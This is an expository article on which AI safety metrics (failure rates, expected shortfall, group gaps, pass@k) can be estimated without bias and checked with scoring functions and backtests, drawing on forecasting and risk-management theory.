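# Which AI safety metrics can be estimated and checked from data

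## What it means to estimate or check a safety metric

An AI safety metric is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, an AI system does something harmful. Developers report these metrics in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models, and regulators have started to rely on them. Most of the metrics are simple. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with rules for scoring the answers. It found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished degrees of severity. Whether anyone can estimate such a metric from data, or later show that a published value was wrong, is a statistical question. Much of the relevant theory comes from weather forecasting, economics and bank regulation.

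### A running example

Suppose an evaluator tests a chat model used by the public. The evaluator draws prompts at random from a stated source, such as last month's traffic, and the model answers each one once. A judge, either a person or another model, gives each answer a harm score Y from 0 (harmless) to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as a failure. In this example, out of every 100 answers, 90 score 0, five score 5, three score 6 and two score 9.

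The failure rate is the probability that a case ends in failure, which is 10% here. If Z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is p = P(Z = 1), which is also the mean of Z.

Expected shortfall over the worst 5% of prompts is the average harm score on those prompts. Here the scores are three 6s and two 9s, so the expected shortfall is 7.2. The formula is (1/0.05) ∫ q(u) du from u = 0.95 to 1, where q(u) is the score that a fraction u of cases stay at or below. A second model whose ten failures all scored 5 would have the same failure rate but an expected shortfall of only 5, so an evaluator might use this metric to distinguish models that fail equally often but differ in how harmful their worst failures are.

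The group gap is the failure rate among one group of users minus the failure rate among another. If the rates are 12% and 8%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The preference share compares the model's answer to each prompt with a second answer, perhaps from a rival model. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person, shown both answers to a randomly chosen prompt, prefers the model's answer.

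### The distribution comes first

All four metrics are functionals. A functional T is a rule that takes a probability distribution F and returns a number T(F), or occasionally several numbers. The mean is the most familiar example, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) gives the general definition. In the running example, F covers which prompts arrive and from whom, how the model answers, and how the judge scores the answers, so F depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because the method of provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol can each change the rate while the model stays the same.

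A model's failure rate depends on the distribution of prompts used to measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's answers failed the harassment test on prompts OpenAI had picked for their difficulty. On conversations resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be flagged under its harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. Differences in labelling may explain some of the gap, but both figures can be correct because they are failure rates on different distributions. OpenAI warns in the card that error rates on the hard prompts do not represent average traffic, and it repeats the warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

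Estimating how many failures to expect requires choosing the right failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. By this calculation, a million turns give 560 flagged answers at the lower rate (0.056%) and 178,000 at the higher (17.8%). The paper also compares models on 90 shared prompts under several definitions of "failure", and the ratios between the models' failure rates change with the definition.

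Categories with similar refusal scores can also differ in exposure. Yu and colleagues propose estimating exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in the conversations they used, which gives an exposure of roughly 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity.

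OpenAI uses a constant to adjust the group gap for the change of distribution. Its fairness test compares answers to users with typically male and typically female names, on prompts chosen to be about ten times harder than normal traffic. OpenAI therefore divides the result by 10, so the accuracy of the reported gap, 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, depends on the accuracy of that factor.

Changing the distribution can even change which of two systems looks better. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, found an example outside chat models, on a benchmark that asks a system to fill in missing links between word meanings in the dictionary database WordNet. The benchmark keeps 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings that Li counts as its proper target. With only those as candidate answers, the model DistMult beat ConvE by 0.0057 on a measure of ranking quality, but ConvE led by 0.0104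 when Li added the omitted meanings. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and it disappeared when Li reweighted the added meanings to match the kept ones in how often they occur in the training data. Reversals may well be uncommon, but a benchmark's ranking does not rule one out.

Someone who runs every question on a benchmark still has to decide whether the score is about accuracy on those questions or accuracy over a wider set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the two. Accuracy over the wider set is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. Two models may therefore differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not over the wider set, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement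 of the work.

Once the distribution is specified, four questions remain, and people often confuse them. For the failure rate, the answer to all four is yes, so it is the easiest metric to explain them with.

### Do the data determine the metric?

Statisticians call a metric "identifiable" if unlimited data of the kind the evaluator already collects would determine its value. Let G be the distribution of everything the evaluator can observe. The data determine the metric if any two states of the world that produce the same G also give the metric the same value. In the running example, the evaluator observes Z for prompts from the stated source, and p is the single number that fixes the distribution of Z.

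This works because "failure" means whatever the judge marks as a failure. If the metric were instead the share of answers that lead to someone's injury, the same judge scores could occur with different numbers of injuries, so collecting more scores would not reveal the true share. Yu and colleagues warn of this kind of mismatch when they say that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. The source of the prompts matters in the same way. Kaur lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from behaviour in a test: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those the system will receive in use, and good behaviour must extend beyond the particular prompts in the test. Adding prompts from the same test set helps meet only the first condition.

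### Can a formula recover it from a sample?

Real samples are finite, so the evaluator needs an estimator, a formula that turns a sample into a guess at T(F). An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value, E[T̂] = T(F), whatever F happens to be. It is convergent if it approaches the true value as the sample size n grows. (The statistician's word for that is "consistent", which has another meaning below.)

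The obvious formula for estimating the failure rate p is k/n, where k is the number of failures and n is the number of cases. It is unbiased because each case has probability p of failing. If the cases are independent, it is also convergent, because its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks as n grows. For a true rate of 10% and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is a little under one percentage point.

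An estimator can be unbiased or consistent without being both. If an evaluator used only the first of 1,000 cases, the estimate would be unbiased, because that case is a failure with probability p, but more data would never improve it. Some people prefer to estimate the failure rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k failures in n prompts, because this formula never returns exactly zero. At a true rate of 10%, it averages 18% on samples of 8 prompts, 10.8% on samples of 98, and 10.08% on samples of 998. It is biased at each of these sizes, but its estimates approach the true rate as the sample grows.

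### Can a score rank rival forecasts?

Suppose the developer commits in advance to a forecast failure rate of 5%, and an outside auditor commits to 10%. Cases then come in, each clearly a failure or not, and someone has to decide who forecast better.

A scoring function S(x, y) is a penalty for having forecast x when y happened. Squared error, (x − y)², is the usual choice. If the true failure rate is 10%, a forecast x meets a failure one time in ten and a non-failure nine times in ten, so its expected penalty is

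0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9x² = (x − 0.10)² + 0.09.

The first term is zero at x = 0.10 and positive everywhere else, and the second does not depend on the forecast, so the honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. Absolute error, |x − y|, behaves very differently, although it looks just as reasonable.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.1000 | 0.10 |
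| 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.1000 | 0.26 |

Absolute error gives the best score to a forecast that the model never fails, because it rewards the median, and the median of a variable that is 0 nine times out of ten is 0. Gneiting found the same problem in a simulation of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean every day, while another forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Squared error ranked them correctly, with 5.07 for the informed forecaster and 7.61 for the other.

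A scoring function S is consistent for a functional T if the true value t = T(F) never has a higher expected penalty than any other forecast x: E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every x and every distribution F under consideration. It is strictly consistent if equality holds only when x = t. A functional is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. The failure rate is elicitable because it is the mean of Z, and squared error is strictly consistent for the mean. Theorems give the conditions other functionals must meet to be elicitable. Expected shortfall is difficult because it averages over a tail whose starting point must also be estimated from the data.

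Elicitability concerns expected penalties, so a worse forecast can still score better by luck on a small sample. If the true failure rate is 10%, a forecast of 5% beats a forecast of 10% on squared error whenever fewer than 7.5% of cases fail. That happens about one time in five with 100 cases and less than one time in a hundred with 1,000.

### Can a backtest reject a single forecast?

Often there is no rival forecast, only the developer's forecast of 5%. A backtest compares earlier forecasts with what then happened, and an absolute backtest checks whether a given forecast is right. It uses an identification function V(x, y), whose expected value is zero exactly when x is the true value of the functional. For the failure rate, we can use V(x, z) = x − z, since its expected value is x − p. The average of V over n cases is x − k/n, the forecast minus the observed share of failures, and the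 tester checks whether this is further from zero than chance would allow.

If the developer's forecast of a 5% failure rate is right, 100 independent prompts should produce about five failures, and would produce ten or more only 2.8% of the time. A tester might reject the forecast if there are ten or more failures. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, describe a similar check that bank supervisors have long used. A bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on 1% of days, and the supervisor counts the days on which it did.

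Passing is weak evidence that the claim is right, though. If the true failure rate is 10%, twice what the developer claims, the claim still passes the 100-prompt test 45% of the time. Nolde and Ziegel note more generally that a pass does not show that a forecast is correct, because a forecast can be wrong in too many ways for the tester to control the chance of passing a wrong one.

A comparative backtest uses a scoring function to determine which of two forecasts is better. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), this comparison requires the metric to be elicitable, but testing whether a single forecast is correct does not. A metric that isn't elicitable could therefore, in principle, allow the test but not the comparison.

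### Who needs the answers

A developer usually has reasons to prefer a low number, and if the number cannot be checked, nothing happens to a developer who reports one that is too low. Without an identification function or a scoring function, it is unclear what an auditor should compute once the outcomes are known. Regulators have the most to lose, since they may write a metric into a rule before anyone asks whether it can be checked. Certain measures of risk to the financial system as a whole allow neither kind of backtest on their own, and *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) calls regulation based solely on them "pointless".

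The choice of test also determines who has the burden of proof. In an absolute backtest, the forecast is accepted unless the data contradict it, so a developer benefits from supplying little data. Nolde and Ziegel favour adding a comparative test, in which the bank's own model is presumed no better than a standard one and the bank must show otherwise. A test of a failure rate can also put the burden on the developer. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 299 prompts without a failure to reject a failure rate of 1% at the usual 5% level.

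A metric can get a yes on all four questions and still go unchecked. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for the new flagship model. This sixfold drop isn't good evidence of improvement, because OpenAI had changed its estimation pipeline in between. When it ran both models through the new pipeline, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content from each, averaged over categories. OpenAI wrote that these changes prevented it from fairly validating the April estimates against GPT-5.5's behavior in production, and that it would prioritize making that comparison possible in future cards.

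## Theorems on which metrics can be scored

Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price included a third forecaster, who said 5 every day, alongside the informed forecaster and the one who always said 0.05. The price is the square of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and variance σ², so its true mean is σ², which changes from day to day. The informed forecaster gives this mean, but each of the other two beats her under some commonly used penalty. In the averages Gneiting reports, relative error is the distance between forecast and outcome, divided by the forecast.

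| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the true mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Always forecasts 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Always forecasts 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Adapts the forecast to the penalty | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Gneiting added the forecaster in the last row to explain the puzzle. This forecaster also knows σ², but gives whatever number has the lowest expected penalty under the measure being used. Under squared error that number is the mean, σ². Under absolute error it is the median, which for this distribution is only 0.455σ². Under relative error it is 2.366σ², because dividing by the forecast reduces the penalty for high forecasts. Giving σ² every day, as the other forecaster did, was therefore best only under squared error. Her forecasts were more than double the median, which raised her absolute error enough for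 a constant forecast of 0.05 to score slightly better.

The US Census Bureau made this mistake when it planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by several measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting points out that nobody can design estimates to minimise both, because each measure has a different best forecast.

Weighting a penalty can also change its best forecast. In the running example, where the mean harm score is 0.61, an evaluator who wants errors on severe cases to count for more might multiply the squared error by the harm score y. By Gneiting's theorem on weighted penalties, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is then E[Y²]/E[Y], which is 3.95/0.61, or about 6.5. A developer who reported the mean would therefore have a higher expected penalty than one who reported about ten times as much.

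### Which penalties suit which metric

For several common functionals, mathematicians have found every scoring function that is consistent. Leonard Savage did this for the mean in 1971. Under mild smoothness conditions, the consistent scoring functions are exactly those of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is convex, meaning that its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines. These are called Bregman functions. The penalty is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at x. To see why it works, let t be the true mean and compare the expected penalties of forecasting x and forecasting t. The terms in φ(y) cancel, and the difference is φ(t) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(t − x). This is the height of the curve at t above the same tangent, so it cannot be negative. If φ has no straight stretches, it is zero only when x = t.

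Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For a failure rate, another popular choice is φ(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), which gives the logarithmic score. Under this score, the penalty for a forecast of x is −log x if the case fails and −log(1 − x) if it does not. Both scores are strictly consistent, but they penalize overconfidence differently. When a failure occurs, lowering the forecast from 10% to 0.1% raises the squared error from 0.81 to 0.998 and the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 6.9.

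For quantiles, the corresponding results are due to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000). The consistent scoring functions for the α-quantile, again under mild conditions, are

S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − α)(g(x) − g(y)),

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise, and g never decreases. With g(x) = x, each unit of overshoot costs 1 − α and each unit of undershoot costs α. For the 95% quantile, guessing too low is therefore 19 times as expensive as guessing too high by the same amount. Raising the forecast a little adds 1 − α per unit in the cases below it and saves α per unit in the cases above it. The two effects balance when a share α of cases lies below the forecast, which is the definition of the quantile. So value at risk, the quantile that banks report, is elicitable.

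Ratios of expectations are elicitable too. If r and s are functions of the outcome and s is always positive, the penalty s(y)x² − 2x·r(y) has expected value E[s(Y)]x² − 2x·E[r(Y)], which is lowest at x = E[r(Y)]/E[s(Y)]. Gneiting gives the general family of penalties, again with one for each convex function φ. Rates such as failures per thousand words of output have this form.

These formulas look unrelated, but one argument produces them all. Kent Osband set it out in his doctoral thesis of 1985, and Gneiting named it Osband's principle. It starts from an identification function V(x, y). Suppose the outcome is a with probability p and b otherwise, and let x be the true value of the functional. A smooth, consistent S has its lowest expected penalty at x, so the derivative of that penalty is zero there:

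p S′(x, a) + (1 − p) S′(x, b) = 0,

where S′ is the derivative with respect to the forecast. The expected value of V is also zero at x:

p V(x, a) + (1 − p) V(x, b) = 0.

Together these imply that S′(x, a)/V(x, a) equals S′(x, b)/V(x, b). If that holds for every pair of outcomes, the ratio does not depend on the outcome, so S′(x, y) = h(x)V(x, y) for some function h. Integrating over x then gives the scoring functions. For the mean, V(x, y) = x − y and the integral is a Bregman function. For the α-quantile, V(x, y) = 1{x ≥ y} − α and the integral is the formula of Thomson and Saerens.

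### A condition that every elicitable metric meets

Finding one strictly consistent scoring function is enough to show that a metric is elicitable. The usual way to show that none exists, which also comes from Osband's thesis, is to find a level set that is not convex. A level set contains all the distributions that share one value of the functional. If a functional is elicitable, its level sets are convex, which means that mixing two distributions with the same value t gives a distribution whose value is also t.

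For an AI safety metric, mixing means pooling prompts from two sources. If a model fails on 10% of coding prompts and 10% of medical prompts, it fails on 10% of any mix of the two, so the failure rate meets the condition.

The proof is short. Let F₀ and F₁ both have the value t, and let F be the mixture that draws from F₁ with probability λ and from F₀ otherwise. For any forecast x, the expected penalty under F is a weighted average:

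E_F[S(x, Y)] = (1 − λ) E_F₀[S(x, Y)] + λ E_F₁[S(x, Y)].

If S is strictly consistent, both terms on the right are lowest only at x = t, so their average is also lowest only at t. Strict consistency also means that the expected penalty under F is lowest at T(F), so T(F) = t.

Variance fails this condition. Suppose every answer to one source of prompts has a harm score of 2 and every answer to another has a score of 8. Within each source the variance is zero, but in an equal blend it is 9. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* derives the general formula, in which m₀ and m₁ are the two means:

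Var(F) = (1 − λ)Var(F₀) + λVar(F₁) + λ(1 − λ)(m₀ − m₁)².

The last term is positive whenever the means differ, so no penalty can reward honest forecasts of the variance alone. This result depends on which distributions are possible. If everyone knows that the mean is zero, the variance is the mean of Y² and is elicitable, but harm scores need not have a mean of zero.

Expected shortfall also fails, a result that made Gneiting's paper famous in finance. His proof builds a counterexample from a few point masses. For example, suppose that 95% of answers to prompts from one source score 0, 2.5% score 4 and 2.5% score 8, while 95% of answers to prompts from another source score 5 and 5% score 6. The worst 5% average 6 in both cases. But in an equal blend, the worst 5% consists of the 8s, the 6s and some of the 5s, and averages 6.25. The 4s are no longer in the worst 5% because the second source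 has so many 5s.

### When the condition is enough

A metric can have convex level sets and still not be elicitable. The standard example is the mode, the most likely value. Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode has no strictly consistent scoring function for outcomes on a continuous scale, even though its level sets are convex. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) lists tail functionals as another example.

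The exceptions disappear under some regularity conditions. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham showed in 2008 that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a harm score in whole numbers from 0 to 10, a functional with convex level sets is elicitable if it is continuous and not constant over any open set of distributions. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues extended this to distributions with bounded densities in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (2014). Their result requires that the functional be continuous and that arbitrarily small changes to any distribution can raise or lower the functional's value. For such a functional, having convex level sets, having an identification function and being elicitable are all equivalent.

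The geometric argument starts with a number x. The distributions whose value is below x form a convex set, as do those whose value is above x, so a flat surface can be placed between the two sets. A distribution's signed distance from this surface is linear in the distribution, so it can be written as an expected value, E[V(x, Y)]. Doing this for every x gives an identification function, V, and integrating V over x gives a scoring function. The integration step is difficult. Steinwart and colleagues found an error in it in an earlier proof by Lambert, could not see a simple repair, and took a different route.

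A metric with an identification function V(t, Y) must have convex level sets, because if V(t, Y) averages zero under two distributions, it also averages zero under any mixture of them. Variance and expected shortfall do not have convex level sets, so neither has an identification function of its own. An auditor who receives only a figure for expected shortfall therefore cannot test it by averaging an identification function over the outcomes, as they could with a failure rate. An absolute backtest of such a metric requires more information from the developer, such as a forecast of where the tail begins for expected shortfall.

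Less is known about metrics that consist of several numbers. In *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation*, Frongillo and Kash (2015) showed that convex level sets do not, in general, guarantee that such a metric is elicitable. In *Open Problem*, Frongillo, Kash and Becker (2016) wrote that, beyond a growing list of special cases, it was still an open question which statistics are elicitable and with which penalties.

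### Changing what the forecaster reports

A negative result applies to one number reported alone, so an auditor might ask for a different report. The simplest change is a one-to-one transformation. If T is elicitable with scoring function S(x, y), and g is one-to-one, then g(T) is elicitable with scoring function S(g⁻¹(x), y). The auditor converts the report back to the original scale and scores it there. For example, if a developer reports "one failure in every 20 cases" instead of "5%", the auditor can take the reciprocal of 20 and apply squared error as before.

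The transformation has to be one-to-one. Squaring the mean is not one-to-one when outcomes can be positive or negative. An outcome that is always −1 and an outcome that is always 1 both have a squared mean of 1, but an equal mixture of them has a squared mean of 0. The level sets are therefore not convex, so the squared mean is not elicitable. This is hardly a practical problem, since anyone can ask for the mean, score it, and then square it.

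Variance needs a little more, because no single obvious number determines it. It equals E[Y²] − (E[Y])², though, and both expectations are elicitable. The pair (mean, variance) is a one-to-one transformation of the pair (E[Y], E[Y²]), so the transform rule makes it elicitable. If the forecaster reports a mean m and a variance v, one strictly consistent penalty is

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)².

The expected score is lowest when m is the true mean of Y and v + m² is the true mean of Y², so v must be the true variance. This makes variance jointly elicitable with the mean. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that expected shortfall is jointly elicitable with value at risk, although that pair cannot be transformed into separately elicitable quantities the way the mean and variance can be transformed into the means of Y and Y².

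Joint scoring evaluates forecasts of the mean and variance together, so the forecaster with the better variance forecast can score worse. In the running example, the true mean is 0.61 and the true variance is about 3.58. Suppose one forecaster reports the variance exactly but puts the mean at 1.5, while another reports the mean exactly but puts the variance at 5. Under the penalty above, the first forecaster's expected penalty is 4.3 more than the minimum, and the second's is only 2.0 more. An auditor who cares only about variance would choose the wrong forecaster based on this comparison.

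In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, Frongillo and Kash (2015) measure how hard a functional is to elicit. Its elicitation complexity is the smallest k such that the functional can be computed from k numbers that are elicitable together. The complexity is 1 for the squared mean, which can be computed from the mean, and at most 2 for the variance.

Without some restriction, the definition would be useless. A single real number has infinitely many digits, enough to encode an entire probability distribution, so a forecaster could in principle report everything in one number and every functional would have complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash rule this out by requiring the reported numbers to have an identification function. They then prove that the variance needs exactly two reports. (A penalty that uses two observations at once can manage with one, an approach developed in *Multi-Observation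 Elicitation* (2017).)

Some metrics can be scored only if the developer reports far more numbers than the metric itself. Suppose an evaluator sorts a model's answers into 50 categories and measures how concentrated they are by the square root of the sum of the squared category probabilities. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* shows that scoring this metric with one observation at a time takes one fewer reported number than there are categories. Here that is 49, as many as it takes to report the whole distribution. The number of reports a metric requires, called its elicitation complexity, therefore indicates how much a developer would have to disclose before an outsider could score it.

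### When both forecasts are wrong

Strict consistency guarantees only that the true value has a lower expected penalty than any other forecast, but an evaluator usually has to choose between two forecasts that are both wrong. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, note that if both forecasts of a single-number functional err on the same side, the one closer to the truth has the lower expected penalty under any strictly consistent scoring function, given weak conditions. If they err on opposite sides, the ranking can depend on which scoring function the evaluator picked. The econometrician Andrew Patton has shown that this can happen even with unlimited data.

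Even for a failure rate, two strictly consistent penalties can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose the true rate is 10%, the developer forecasts 5% and the auditor forecasts 16%. The developer's forecast is better on expected squared error (0.0925 against 0.0936), but the auditor's is better on expected logarithmic score (0.340 against 0.346, where lower is better). Collecting more cases would only make the difference in ranking clearer.

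*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains where such disagreements come from. It shows that every consistent scoring function for a mean or a quantile is a weighted average of simple ones, called elementary scores, each of which has its own threshold θ. For a failure rate, suppose an operator turns on a safeguard whenever the forecast rate is above θ. The elementary score gives a penalty of θ for each case in which the safeguard was on and no failure occurred, and 1 − θ for each failure that occurred with the safeguard off.

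In the example, the two forecasts lead to different decisions only if θ lies between 5% and 16%. In that range, an operator using the auditor's forecast turns the safeguard on and one using the developer's leaves it off. The true rate is 10%, so turning it on is the better choice only when θ is below 10%. The auditor's forecast is therefore more useful to operators with thresholds from 5% to 10%, and the developer's to those with thresholds from 10% to 16%. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so the developer, whose forecast is more useful over the wider range, scores better. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which puts more weight on low thresholds, where the auditor does better.

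A Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, shows this by plotting each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every consistent scoring function. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the scoring function. With real data the check takes finitely many comparisons, because the curves can jump or change slope only at values that appear among the forecasts and outcomes.

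Ehm and colleagues tried the diagram on several sets of forecasts. For US recessions, they compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on interest rates, over 186 quarters. The professionals had the lower average score at every threshold, although the difference was statistically clear only at low ones. For inflation, they compared the professionals with a survey of consumers over 129 quarters. The curves crossed, with the professionals doing better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the high inflation up to 1992. The uncertainty bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so neither group was clearly better.

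Clear-cut rankings may be rare when data are scarce. In an artificial dataset designed to resemble a public forecasting survey, ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster scored better than the other under every consistent penalty in only three of the 45 pairs.

Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should specify both the functional and the one penalty that will decide the ranking. Ehm and colleagues agree when forecasters are paid by results, but point out that many forecasts serve users for whom errors have different or unknown consequences. A published failure rate serves such users, since a hospital and a games company could reasonably set very different thresholds. If an evaluator needs a single ranking, Fissler and Ziegel advise fixing the penalty before looking at the data and telling the forecasters what it is. Otherwise the developer and the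 auditor in the example could each wait for the data and then choose a strictly consistent scoring function that ranks their own forecast first.

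## Theorems on unbiased estimation and sample size

Developers usually estimate a metric from a sample of n test cases, but for some metrics no formula applied to n cases gives the right answer on average. A formula that does is called an unbiased estimator, and *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (Halmos, 1946) shows when one exists. Roughly, a metric has an unbiased estimator based on n cases only if it behaves like a polynomial of degree at most n in the distribution of outcomes.

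### The polynomial condition

The condition is easiest to prove for pass-or-fail trials. Suppose n independent cases each fail with probability p, and c of them fail. An estimator assigns a number δ(c) to each possible count, and its average over repeated samples is

E[δ(c)] = Σ δ(c) · C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c),

where the sum runs over c from 0 to n and C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c cases out of n. This is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whatever values the evaluator picks for δ. A quantity that isn't such a polynomial therefore has no unbiased estimator from n trials.

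Every polynomial of degree at most n in the failure probability p has an unbiased estimator based on n cases. If c of the n cases failed, an evaluator can estimate p² with the share of pairs in which both cases failed, c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)), because both cases in any given pair fail with probability p². Similarly, the share of triples in which all three cases failed estimates p³, and so on up to the nth power. Kolmogorov proved the full result in 1950, according to Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*.

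The evaluator also has no choice of formula, because a quantity has at most one unbiased estimator based on c. Lecture notes for Simon Fraser University's *STAT 801* show this for p itself, and the same argument works for other quantities. Let h(c) be the difference between two unbiased estimators of the same quantity. The average of h(c) is a polynomial in p that equals zero for every p, so all its coefficients must be zero. The constant term is h(0), so h(0) is zero. The coefficient of p is then n·h(1), so h(1) is zero too. Repeating this step shows that h(c) is zero for every later value of c, so the two estimators are identical.

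For harm scores and other outcomes, the same reasoning applies to a blend of two sources of prompts. If a share λ of the prompts comes from the second source, the expected value of any estimator based on n cases is a polynomial in λ of degree at most n. This polynomial condition restricts how a metric changes across all values of λ, whereas convex level sets restrict it only when the two sources have the same value. The mean is linear in λ, so one case is enough, while the variance needs two because its formula in the previous section contains λ(1 − λ).

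The failure rate p can be estimated without bias from one trial. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, p(1 − p), requires at least two trials, and its unbiased estimator is c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)), where c is the number of failures in n trials. With one failure in 10 trials, this estimator gives 0.10, while plugging in the observed failure rate gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Several familiar quantities fail for every fixed n. As p approaches zero, 1/p grows without limit and log p falls without limit, but an estimator with only n + 1 possible values cannot average more than the largest of them or less than the smallest. *Nonestimable parametric functions for some discrete distributions* (1987) proves that this rules out any quantity with an unbounded range when there are finitely many outcomes. The square root of p stays bounded, but its slope near zero does not, and no polynomial behaves like that.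 The distance between p and a claimed rate of 5%, |p − 0.05|, has a corner at 0.05. (Similar corners bias estimates of the largest gap among user groups.)

Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, used the condition to work out how to judge a model from its outputs, without access to its probabilities. Suppose a simulated user should be hostile in 10% of conversations, as real users are. An evaluator draws 10 conversations and penalizes the simulator by the squared difference between the observed hostile share and 10%. A simulator that is hostile 5.6% of the time then has a lower expected penalty than one that is hostile exactly 10% of the time, because its share varies less between samples. Subtracting an unbiased estimate of that variance makes the expected penalty lowest at exactly 10%. No such correction exists for the logarithmic penalty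 at any fixed number of draws.

### Sampling until the first failure

An evaluator can avoid some of these limits by letting the number of trials depend on the outcomes. Suppose she tests until the first failure and records the number of trials N, including the failing one. The first trial always takes place, and if it passes, which has probability 1 − p, the expected number of further trials is again E[N]. So E[N] = 1 + (1 − p)E[N], which gives E[N] = 1/p. N is therefore an unbiased estimator of 1/p, which is possible because N has no upper limit.

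Lengyel shows that this design gives unbiased estimators for exactly those functions that have a power series around p = 1, including the logarithm. If the first failure comes on trial N, the estimate of log p is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), so a first failure on the fourth trial gives −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3). The square root now has an unbiased estimator too. The absolute value |p − 0.05| still doesn't, because it has a corner at p = 0.05 and the average of an estimator under this design is a smooth function of p.

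The same theorem produces a rather poor estimator of the failure rate p. After a single run, the only unbiased estimate of p is 1 if the first trial failed and 0 otherwise, so a run of 2 trials and a run of 20,000 give the same estimate.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1945 running trials until a chosen number of failures, r, have occurred, and estimating the failure rate p by (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is now the total number of trials. For rare failures the typical error is about p/√(r − 2), so the error relative to p depends only on r. With r = 27, the error is about 20% of the failure rate, whether that rate is one in a hundred, which would take about 2,700 trials, or one in a million, which would take about 27 million.

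### The chance of a failure in many uses

For severe harms, a developer may care less about the failure rate than about whether any failure will occur. If uses are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k uses is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers use the same formula for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with p as the chance that one attempt succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance per attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts.

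This quantity is a polynomial of degree k in p, so it has an unbiased estimator from n trials if n is at least k. To find it, pick k of the n trials at random and ask whether they include a failure. Any particular set of k trials is free of failures with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the sets gives

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced this estimator for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a programming problem. They ran 200 attempts per problem, used k up to 100, and averaged the results over 164 problems.

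With 10 trials, one failure and k = 5, the unbiased estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50, which is the chance that the one failing trial is among the five picked. The plug-in estimate, which uses the observed failure rate of 10%, is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. This is the correct value if the true rate is also 10%, but the number of failures varies from sample to sample. Over repeated samples of 10 at that true rate, the plug-in estimate averages only 0.35, while the unbiased estimate averages 0.41.

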